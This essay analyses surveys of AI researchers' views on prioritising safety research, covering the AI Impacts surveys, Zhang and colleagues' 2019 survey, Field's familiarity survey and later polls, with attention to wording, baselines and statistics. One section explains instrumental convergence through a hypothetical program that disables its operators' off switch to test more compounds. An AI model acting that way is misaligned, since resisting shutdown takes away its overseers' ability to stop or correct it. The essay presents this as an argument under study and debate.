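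Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. Grace argues that they could have seen only the first three pages, and that only the third mentions human extinction. Even if all 492 left in protest and would have opposed more safety research, counting them would still leave 59% in favor of it.

Her reply is weaker on the second concern, that the framing affects people's answers. Everybody got the question on the third page, which lists "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as one of the outcomes, so most people who reached the prioritization question had presumably already read those words. The prioritization question itself also includes research on existential risks among its examples, so a vague invitation does not remove the framing.

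The best evidence on this point comes from outside the AI Impacts series. Zhang and colleagues defined safety without mentioning existential risk, and 68% of respondents still wanted it prioritized more. The majority is therefore unlikely to depend on thoughts of extinction, though these may add a few points to it or move some people from "more" to "much more".

### The moving baseline

Because respondents compare what they want with what society does now, the percentage who answer "more" can stay the same even if the level they want changes. Suppose ten researchers each have a preferred percentage of AI research that should be on safety, and answer "more" if it is above the current percentage.

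| Situation | Actual level | Level they believe | The ten preferred levels | Share wanting more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2% | 2% | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 70% |
| Later year, same preferences | 4% | 4% | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 40% |
| Later year, preferences doubled | 4% | 4% | 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 20 | 70% |
| Later year, growth unnoticed | 4% | 2% | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 70% |

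Safety research doubles from the first year to the later one. If the researchers want the same amount as before, the share wanting more falls to 40%, because three who wanted more now have at least as much as they wanted. For the share to stay at 70%, the amounts they want have to rise too. In the third row, the amount each researcher wants doubles, but a poll reporting only the combined share would show no change in opinion.

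The researchers in the last row have not noticed that safety research has grown, so they give the same answers as before. A flat percentage can therefore mean either that researchers want more safety research than they used to or that they are unaware of its growth, which most AI researchers have little reason to track.

The baseline may also have moved down for respondents who judge priority by safety's share of AI research, since total AI research has grown quickly too. Suppose a field publishes 20 safety papers out of 1,000 in one year and 30 out of 3,000 a few years later. The number of safety papers has grown by 50%, but their share has fallen from 2% to 1%. A respondent who always wanted a 2% share would answer "about the same" in the first year and "more" in the later one.

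The share of researchers who want safety research prioritized more has stayed at about 70% since 2022, but the amount of safety research they want may have risen. That depends partly on how much safety research has grown and partly on how respondents measure it. There are some signs that researchers have become more concerned. In the 2024 survey, the combined forecast for when machines will outdo people at every task moved another five years earlier, to 2042. Portfolio also reports that the median answer to the general question about the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

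If the baseline had not changed, we might have expected these changes to lead more people to want extra safety research. One possible explanation for the small response is that society was already doing more, which satisfied some people just as others became worried. Another is that most of the people who became more worried had already answered "more" and could only move to "much more". The remaining 30% or so may also have reasons that do not depend on dates or probabilities. For example, someone may think that nobody yet knows how to do useful safety research, regardless of how soon she expects powerful machines.

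Respondents may not have a preferred level in mind. Most people asked whether society should give more priority to cancer research would probably say yes without knowing the budget. If respondents now react to "AI safety research" in the same way, their answers express approval of the aim, and the baseline and exact definition matter much less. The result of adding the bias example fits this reading, but it would also fit if respondents already counted work on bias as safety research.

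### How much more, at whose expense, and which research

The question does not define how large an increase counts as "more", so a researcher who wants one extra professorship in each large university and another who wants a tenth of the field to switch to safety can both choose it. If safety were 2% of AI research, doubling it would mean moving only about 2% of other AI research to safety, so even a supporter of "much more" might want only a small increase in absolute terms. AI Impacts could measure the increase respondents want by asking what percentage of AI research should be on safety and what percentage they think is on safety now. This would also solve most of the problem with the baseline.

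Respondents do not have to say where the money for more safety research should come from. It could come from capabilities research, from medicine or defence, or from an increase in overall research spending. A researcher can choose "more" expecting her own grants to be untouched, and she might answer differently if she had to give up a doctoral student to a safety group.

Many supporters of more safety research do not seem to want slower progress in AI. When the 2024 survey repeated the question about which rate of progress would make respondents most hopeful, Portfolio reports, 34% chose a slower rate than the current one, 29% the current rate and 34% a faster one. Since 72% wanted more safety research, at least 38% must have wanted it without choosing slower progress, if both figures hold for the whole sample. These people may think that safety research makes faster progress acceptable,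 or that both can advance together.

The result is also weak evidence of which safety research respondents want. In the same survey, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% thought so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% thought so of powerful AI with badly set goals, and 43% of AI causing a catastrophe. So at least 26% of researchers must want more safety research while thinking badly set goals deserve little or no concern. They may be thinking of tools for detecting deepfakes, or of policy research, which the examples explicitly include. A funder who took the 72% as support for work on Russell's problem would be counting people who may not want it.

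## The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues

In autumn 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers how much priority safety research should have. Of those asked, 68% wanted it prioritized more, compared with 49% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and 69% in its 2022 survey. Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition of safety research, and they warn that this may explain the difference from 2016. The figures therefore don't establish that nearly all of the increase had happened by October 2019.

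### The design of the survey

Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers and collected answers from 16 September to 13 October. The researchers either had papers at the 2018 NeurIPS or ICML conference, or had published there in 2015 and answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Of these, 524 people (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire, which took a median of 17 minutes. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card. Besides safety, the questionnaire covered AI forecasts, immigration, trust in institutions and military uses of AI, and only 284 people received the two safety questions.

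Those 284 respondents first read Zhang and colleagues' broad definition of safety research, which covers robustness, trustworthiness and doing what the operator intends. They rated their familiarity with this research from 0 to 4, then said how much groups such as the tech industry, academia and governments should prioritize it compared with today.

This is close to what Jha and colleagues call Task Reliability. A face-recognition system that tracks protesters exactly as the police intend would do well by this definition, whatever its effect on society.

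### Familiarity and support

Respondents rated their familiarity with safety research from 0 to 4. Only 3% chose 0, meaning not familiar at all, which the questionnaire illustrated as hearing of the topic for the first time. Another 25% chose 1, 32% chose 2, 25% chose 3 and 15% chose 4, or "very familiar". The questionnaire gave having worked on the topic as an example of a 4, so some of the 15% had probably done safety research in this broad sense. Self-ratings don't measure what respondents actually knew, and Field later asked about specific safety concepts.

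The answers on priority are easiest to read beside the ones AI Impacts published for 2016 and 2022:

| Answer | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 24% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 38% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 30% | 33% |
| Don't know | not offered | 3% | not offered |

AI Impacts reports that 69% of respondents chose one of the top two answers in 2022, though the rounded figures in the table add up to 68%. The share answering "more" hardly differs between the surveys. Nearly all of the increase is in "much more", which doubled between 2016 and 2019, while "about the same" shrank. On a scale from −2 to 2, leaving out the "don't knows", the average answer was 0.45 in 2016, 0.93 in 2019 and 0.89 in 2022.

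Familiarity with safety research only weakly predicted support for it. Each step up the familiarity scale was associated with a priority score 0.10 higher, so the predicted score for someone very familiar with the research is about 0.4 above that for someone who has never heard of it. The 0.10 estimate is about twice its standard error and falls to 0.09 after adjustment for gender, region and employer. Zhang and colleagues do not mark either estimate as statistically significant.

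Academics and industry researchers had almost identical scores after adjustment, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Academics were overrepresented, making up 80% of respondents compared with 68% of a sample of people who did not respond, but the similar scores suggest that this did not skew the results much.

Men scored 0.48 lower than women and people of other genders, the only difference Zhang and colleagues mark as significant. That gap is as large as the rise in the average score since 2016. A change in the share of men cannot explain the rise, since men made up 92% of respondents in 2016 and 91% in 2019.

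We do not know whether seniority predicted support for more safety research. Zhang and colleagues collected graduation years and citation counts but left both out of this analysis. PhD students were over-represented among respondents, but even if they were 20 percentage points more likely than others to want more safety research, correcting the imbalance would lower overall support by less than three points.

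Another result suggests that respondents who supported safety research were also willing to accept a small demand on their own time. Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a discussion of at least an hour with the lead and senior authors about the ethics of publishing a possibly harmful result. Even though the question told respondents to consider the time this would take researchers, 59% agreed, and people who gave safety research a higher priority were more likely to agree.

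### How the wording differs from AI Impacts' question

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains the text of the earlier question, which AI Impacts used again in 2022. The last column of the table shows how the 2019 version probably affected the share of respondents who wanted more, compared with AI Impacts' version.

| Part of the question | AI Impacts | Zhang and colleagues | Probable effect |
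|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of the research | Minimizing potential risks | Robustness, trustworthiness and doing what the operator intends | Up |
| Safety gains from greater capability | Excluded | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Interpretability | Only if done for safety, without a focus on capabilities | Any that makes algorithms interpretable to humans | Unclear |
| Other examples | Existential risk, formal verification, policy for public benefit | Robustness to unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, the operator's true intentions | Up |
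| Who should prioritize it | Society | For instance, industry, academia and governments | Unclear |
| Point of comparison | How much it is currently prioritized | Today | None |
| "I don't know" | Not offered | Offered | Down slightly |
| Earlier questions | Forecasts and the long-run effects of AI, including extinction | Governance problems, trust in institutions, familiarity with safety | Down slightly |

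The new statement of the aim probably matters most. Hardly any engineer objects to making AI more robust and trustworthy, because those are also qualities of a good product. A researcher who thinks people exaggerate the risks of AI might see little need for research on "minimizing potential risks" but readily support the 2019 version. Dropping existential risk from the examples also increases support. Dropping policy research on the public benefits of AI, which appeals to many people, reduces support, but probably by less.

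A wider definition of safety research includes something that more people want to see more of, but it also counts more existing work as safety research. Someone who includes every paper on adversarial images or interpretability may conclude that there is already plenty.

Naming the actors could also raise or lower support for safety research. A respondent may easily think of a company that does too little about safety, but the mention of academia may remind her that money for safety research could come from her own field.

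Excluding the eight people who chose "don't know" raises the share wanting more only slightly, to 193 out of 276, or 70%.

The earlier question that mentions extinction probably made AI Impacts' respondents a little more worried. But they probably hadn't read Stuart Russell's argument just before answering the prioritization question. The Russell question and the prioritization question are both numbered "6 of 7" in the printout, which suggests that each person saw only one of them.

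Some evidence suggests that the wording changed answers. The share who wanted safety research to have less priority was 13% in 2016 and 11% in 2022 under AI Impacts' question, but 5% under the 2019 question. The difference between 2019 and 2022 is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2019 definition may have left out the things that opponents disliked. Opposition could also have fallen by more than half and then risen again, but that explanation is less simple.

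### When support rose

AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own because the questions were reworded and framing can have large effects on answers. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that within twenty years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. But the median was 0.01% among respondents who first considered several particular jobs and then estimated the chance that machines could do all jobs by the same date.

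Opinions on a five-point scale are probably steadier than forecasts of unprecedented events. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested adding an example about bias to the definition, and the answers barely changed. But they kept the rest of the definition the same, so the rewriting in 2019 could have changed the answers more.

The midpoint between the 2016 and 2022 figures is 59%. For most of the rise to have come after 2019, the new wording must have lifted the 2019 share from below 59% to 70%, an effect of more than 11 points. If the new wording added only six points, about the size of the difference in opposition, then 15 of the 20 points had come by 2019. Most of the rise had probably come by then, but a friendlier definition could plausibly have added more than 11 points.

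If the questions are comparable, researchers became much more supportive between mid-2016 and autumn 2019. If they are not, the change could have come at any time between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Either way, it came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and before the 2023 public letters calling for a pause in AI development and warning of extinction, so none of these events can have caused it. The 2016 and 2022 surveys are enough to show this without the 2019 survey, because AI Impacts used the same definition and question in both and collected the 2022 answers between 12 June and 3 August.

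The 2019 survey can help rule out events from 2020 to 2022 as causes of the change. These include OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and the decision by NeurIPS that year to require statements on the social impact of papers and to reject four papers on ethical grounds. If the change had already happened by 2019, these events came too late to cause it. If the surveys' definitions may not be comparable, however, these events can't be ruled out.

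### What could have caused it

On the early reading, it seems unlikely that researchers wanted more safety research because they believed powerful AI was closer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the companion paper on the same survey's forecasts, reports a combined estimate of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, which is not significantly different from the 2016 estimate.

Debate within the field is a better candidate. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) analysed publications on the subject and found a significant increase in research activity since 2015, so the timing fits either reading. If these arguments persuaded people, we would expect researchers who knew the subject well to be more supportive than those who did not. They were, but only by 0.10 per step of familiarity. At that rate, average familiarity would have had to rise by nearly five steps to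 produce the whole 0.48 increase in the average score, and the scale spans only four. Debate could still have influenced people who never followed it closely, by making concern about AI respectable. In that case, familiarity would be a poor measure of the debate's effect.

Another possibility is that few people changed their minds and newcomers brought different views. If so, people who took part twice would have given stable answers, and there would be more support among junior researchers, which Zhang and colleagues did not report on. Newcomers are unlikely to account for the whole rise by 2019. If a third of that year's respondents were newcomers, 80% of them wanted more safety research, and everyone else stayed at 49%, the total would be 59%, an increase about half as large as the one observed. The 2019 respondents were also not much less experienced than those of 2016. *When Will AI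 Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the 2016 respondents had started their PhDs an average of 8.6 years earlier. The 2019 respondents had finished their first degrees an average of about ten years earlier.

Newcomers explain the change much better on the late reading, because they had six years to arrive. If they made up 60% of the 2022 respondents and their support was the same 80%, total support would be 68%, close to the 69% that AI Impacts found. Which explanation researchers prefer may therefore depend on whether they accept the 2019 figure.

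Visible failures of deployed systems, such as biased software in courts or crashes of self-driving cars, could also have raised support. If they did, we would expect researchers to worry most about specific faults in systems already in use. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of 13 issues over the next ten years. Fairness in criminal justice scored 2.59, the safety of autonomous vehicles 2.58 and preventing critical system failures, such as a regional power cut lasting several days, 2.57. Making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" came tenth, at 2.35.

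That ranking fits the explanation, but there are no equivalent ratings from 2016, so we can't tell from it whether these worries had grown. Failures of deployed systems also don't easily explain why researchers rated Russell's problem as more important in 2022 than in 2016, because his argument is about highly advanced AI. A car crash gives researchers little reason to change their minds about that, unless they see it as a small case of a machine pursuing the wrong objective. Debate within the field would explain the rise in both answers somewhat better.

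Answers from the same people at different times would best show whether views have changed. The only published comparison of this kind concerns forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that 49 researchers who forecast human-level machine intelligence in both 2016 and 2019 did not significantly change their dates. This is weak evidence that views on AI are stable, but a researcher can change her priorities without changing her forecast.

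In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed either earlier survey and repeated the questions they had received before, along with some of Zhang and colleagues' questions. Its page on the 2022 results gives no figures from this panel. If people who answered "about the same" in 2016 had mostly moved to "more" or "much more", newcomers could not be the main cause of the change. If the repeated questions include both versions of the priority question, the panel could also show how many points the 2019 wording accounted for.

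## The 2025 survey of experts' familiarity with safety arguments

Field asked respondents how familiar they were with particular safety concepts, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked about safety research as a whole. Most respondents in Field's survey knew little or nothing about the more specialized concepts, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who knew the concepts were somewhat less likely to dismiss the risks, but the survey can't show whether knowledge was the cause.

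### Who answered

Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10% responded. Most of those invited had written NeurIPS papers. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

Of the respondents, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did other work. The survey had 111 respondents, but fewer seem to have answered many of the questions. The percentages match 86 answers exactly (57, 14, 8 and 7 people), and the safety researchers' average ratings are consistent with answers from seven people. With 86 answers, chance alone could shift the 77% figure by nine points in either direction.

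Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. The 14 industry staff are also too few to represent the companies that build AI. Excluding the safety researchers would lower the 77% only to about 75%, but it would change the results about familiarity much more.

### What respondents knew

Respondents rated their knowledge of four safety concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Field published the shares near the two ends of the scale, and the middle column below shows the remaining share.

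| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to evaluate and control AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 16% | 21% |
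| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser, better informed and had longer to reflect | 77% | 15% | 8% |

In the survey, 21% of respondents knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the share who "had heard of" the concept, but that share must be larger.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Field asked about standard machine learning concepts too, and 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Many of them must do this regularly. Something similar may be true of instrumental convergence. 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, so at least 14% must have agreed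 while barely knowing the term.

### Instrumental convergence

Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The argument starts from the observation that agents with very different goals can have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

A hypothetical program has 100 days to test possible antibiotics, one a day, and its objective is to test as many as possible. There is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off after day 50. If it leaves the switch alone, it will test an average of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 compounds. If it spends the first two days disabling the switch, it will test 98. A program that always picks the plan with the highest expected score will therefore disable the switch.

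The calculation would give the same numbers for a program that translates one poem a day as for the one working on antibiotics, and a second computer would help either program do more. Neither needs to fear death or be conscious to have a reason to stay on, since staying on is only a means to its goal. This is the general form of Russell's second reason for concern.

However, the conclusion depends on several assumptions. The program has to compare plans that run over many days, have information about the switch and be able to disable it quickly. If disabling it took 11 days, the program would test only 89 compounds and would do better to leave the switch alone. It would also do better to leave the switch alone if its objective gave enough weight to obeying the operators. And a program that translates one sentence and then stops has no long plan to interrupt. A researcher can therefore understand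 the argument and still doubt that future AI systems will resemble the antibiotics program.

### Tools and agents

This doubt runs through the two clusters of opinion that Field reports. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who agreed with one of the following statements tended to agree with the others:

- Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives (37% of all respondents agreed).
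- Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated (43%).
- We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly (35%).

The second cluster is the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. It combines the beliefs that self-preservation drives will emerge and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

For someone with the tool view, the ability to switch an AI off is a good objection to much safety work, because a system with no goals has no reason to resist. People with this view also tend to object that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about. People with the agent view tend to reject both objections. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that AIs can be turned off if they behave badly. Another, closer to the tool view, wrote that current language models "have no intrinsic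 motivations or objectives".

These views also varied with whether and how soon people wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI). On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI rated it 1.8.

People can hold either view without thinking safety research is harmful, and only 17% of respondents agreed that it often slows important progress and wastes time. Industry staff disagreed even more strongly (1.9 on average) than safety researchers (2.1).

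Field's clusters are groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, not groups of people, and many respondents held a mixture of views. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper on existential risk and economic growth, goes further than the data when it describes the clusters as "two polarized camps". Since 43% said catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have said both. Holding both views is sensible for someone who thinks the risk is 2% but that newspapers make it sound like 50%.

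### How familiarity went with concern

Field measured the relation between familiarity and opinion with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation.

| Familiarity with | AIs will be tools | Risks are overstated | We can turn AIs off | Drives will emerge | Researchers should be concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
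| Scalable oversight | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Respondents who knew about scalable oversight or instrumental convergence were less likely to hold the tool view, but they were hardly more likely than others to say that researchers should be concerned.

Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, which seems overstated. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With about 85 people, a correlation must be at least 0.21 in size to pass the usual test of significance. The paper marks some smaller correlations as significant, including one of −0.18, which would need about 120 people to pass the test.

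The seven or eight safety researchers may also account for much of the pattern. Among respondents who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, 15% (three of 20, in a sample of 86) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average rating was 1.29. If all seven were among the 20, removing them leaves three of 13, or 23%, and chance could easily explain the remaining difference from 41%.

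A rough calculation gives a similar answer for instrumental convergence. Safety researchers rated "risks are overstated" 1.7 points lower than everyone else did. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, these differences would produce a correlation of about −0.16, compared with the published −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. So the result may mostly show that people who join a safety fellowship know safety terms and worry about the risks.

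### Does knowledge raise concern?

Field writes that the gap in safety literacy "appears to significantly influence risk assessment", and *The Economics of p(doom)* also treats the link as causal, attributing experts' disagreement partly to their different exposure to safety considerations. But the influence could run the other way. A student who is already worried about AI has a good reason to read about it, and will pick up the terms. Something else, such as having friends who work on safety, could also lead to both worry and familiarity.

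Grace and colleagues give a similar warning about their larger 2023 survey, which found a link between having thought more about smarter-than-human machines and expecting extinction. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because two tables in their appendix conflict. In one, 71% of the people who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, against 34% of the others. In the other, both groups have a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if the 71% figure is right.

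*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which uses AI Impacts' 2022 data, also found more support for prioritizing safety research among people who had thought more about advanced AI. It can't separate cause from selection either.

Another of Field's results shows that such correlations can be misleading. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a way of modelling many variables that depend on their neighbours, were more likely to say that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about. The correlation was 0.28, stronger than most of those for the safety concepts. This is probably because people who know about Markov random fields differ from others in age or training, not because learning about them makes people less concerned. The kind of knowledge also matters. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), students who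 had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree that the risk of extinction deserves priority.

Refusals to answer could make familiarity with safety arguments seem related to concern when it isn't. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading AI Impacts' questions. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 40 know the safety arguments, and half of the informed and half of the uninformed are concerned. If 10 of the 20 informed sceptics refuse and everyone else answers, 67% of informed respondents (20 of 30) are concerned, compared with 50% of uninformed ones (30 of 60).

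Well-informed people also disagree, which suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main source of disagreement. When Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than staff at the leading companies. Someone could also read the whole literature and still hold some objections. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs three of these, including the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, according to which people would have many chances to step in before a catastrophe. This argument is similar to the claim that we can always turn AIs off, but more careful.

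### What experiments have found

Field's survey also included a small experiment, the only part that can show cause and effect. Each respondent rated the nine statements before and after reading a randomly chosen passage, which took less than five minutes. Three passages were warnings: Russell's argument, an essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of technology, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

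Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field could not distinguish the effect from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, the experiment would usually detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more on the five-point scale, if people's ratings before and after were fairly similar. Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points on whether risks are overstated, so the experiment could have missed an effect nearly half that size.

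Reading safety arguments can also prompt objections. One respondent criticized a reading for extrapolating "naively" from a graph. In the pilot study *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, 28 machine learning researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field and disliked philosophical or speculative ones. The pilot measured whether they liked, agreed with and learned from the readings, but not whether they changed their minds.

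Much larger experiments with the public did find an effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people different news headlines about AI. According to the abstract, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks across 10,800 participants without reducing worry about immediate harms. But a headline contains very little argument. It may raise concern by bringing a danger to mind, and researchers who already know the field may react differently.

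A longer presentation seemed to have a larger effect on newcomers. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction and Kestin raised counterarguments. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Their average rose by 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

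The 12-point rise after Soares's talk is weaker evidence that the arguments raise concern than it first appears. Before the talk, attendees who already knew the arguments gave similar estimates to those who didn't. If hearing the arguments permanently added 12 points, the first group should have started higher. The effect may fade, or newcomers who choose to attend such a talk may already be more worried than most. There was also no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt they ought to report more concern after listening to Soares.

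A better experiment would randomly assign AI researchers to learn the arguments and check that they understood them. Detecting a change of 0.2 points on Field's scale would require about 330 people in each group. The experimenters would also need to survey participants again months later and pay them enough that sceptics stayed to the end. Some participants should also learn the best replies to the arguments. To find out whether concern leads people to learn, researchers could survey the same people every year and see whether those who become worried then learn more of the concepts.

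### Support without the arguments

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". At least 40% must therefore have been in both groups, which is more than half of those who thought researchers should be concerned. Some of them may know the idea under another name, but many probably agreed for other reasons.

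Their agreement may be shallow, since saying that researchers "should be concerned" about catastrophes sounds responsible and doesn't commit them to anything. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* argues that the field's inaction rests more on an unexamined assumption that things will go well, absent overwhelming evidence otherwise, than on a confident belief that they will. Someone who assumes this could easily tick "agree" and not think about the subject again.

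Others may want researchers to be concerned for firm reasons that have nothing to do with off switches. One respondent was most worried about corporations using AI unethically, and another about slow harms to society such as fake news and rising inequality. Learning about instrumental convergence might not change what these people want.

The same uncertainty applies to the roughly 70% who want more safety research in the AI Impacts surveys. Explaining the arguments wouldn't necessarily persuade either kind of supporter to back alignment work, because the researchers in Gates's interviews were fairly evenly split on the alignment argument after hearing it. A survey could start to tell these supporters apart by asking which catastrophe they have in mind.

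## What researchers name as the main risk when no argument is put to them

In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" without suggesting any dangers. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, while malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up more than twice as often. That December, AI Impacts asked researchers to rate a list of possible dangers, and 46% thought powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. Neither question included an argument like Russell's, so the difference between the results is probably due more to the form of the question.

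### An open question to 4,000 researchers

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues drew their sample from papers posted on the preprint site arXiv under four AI subject headings between January 2020 and February 2024. They randomly selected 99,516 of the 165,226 authors, sent each an invitation and two reminders, and offered no payment. This population is wider than the one AI Impacts surveys because it includes scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

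O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, 4% of the people they invited, and AI Impacts uses that lower figure when comparing the survey unfavourably with its own. AI Impacts also objects that the UCL team excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys and doesn't appear to have measured how non-respondents differed.

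These criticisms are fair, but accounting for them would not raise the 3.4% figure to a large share. Even if the people who worry most about existential risk had been only a third as likely to answer as everyone else, they would make up less than 10% of the researchers invited.

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question about their worries. After topic-modelling software proved unhelpful, the team read the answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the shares add up to about 137%. The table lists the eight most common worries, followed by the four closest to Russell's.

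| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment of people | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, but its rank depends on how finely the team divided the subject. If no answer fell into more than one of the last four categories, 10.4% of researchers named a worry about advanced AI, about as many as named malicious use. If the categories overlapped completely, only 4.0% did. O'Donovan and colleagues group four categories about how people use AI into a cluster of nearly 25%, but they don't publish a combined figure for the four about advanced AI. Even 10.4% is well below 25%,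 so their main finding holds, though "3%" understates how many researchers had Russell's sort of problem in mind.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting of answers into categories, also writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. She found that few of the people who wrote about misuse described a particular case, so the boundaries between categories are loose. The paper defines misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but its example is an answer about a powerful tool in "the wrong hands", which would fit malicious use just as well.

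Doubt that artificial general intelligence will ever arrive explains only part of why so few respondents named existential risk or alignment as the main risk. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that it is inevitable, and only 5% of them named either one, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

The question didn't specify a time frame, so many respondents may have thought only of the systems they knew. They answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before replying (Tech Brew, *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 2025), so researchers might answer differently now.

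### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

In a more recent poll, a higher share of respondents chose alignment. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written papers on AI and machine learning. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 37.9% considered malicious use by people, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, the greatest risk of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, economic disruption and weaker institutions. Misaligned systems came third with 20.4%.

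These percentages represent 39, 29 and 21 people. If the 103 participants were a random sample, chance alone could move each figure by eight or nine points in either direction. Malicious use's lead over misalignment would be just too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between structural effects and misalignment could easily disappear in a second poll. The sample may also be far from random. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives a response rate, and 44% of the participants came from Europe compared with 21% from North America. The poll is reasonable evidence that misalignment is not most researchers' chief worry, but it gives a poor estimate of how many researchers worry about it most.

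The UCL survey had respondents write their own answers, while Cybernews appears to have given them a few broad options. Someone who would never have thought of alignment unprompted may still pick it from a list, so the difference between 4% and 20% doesn't establish that concern about alignment rose in the two years between the surveys.

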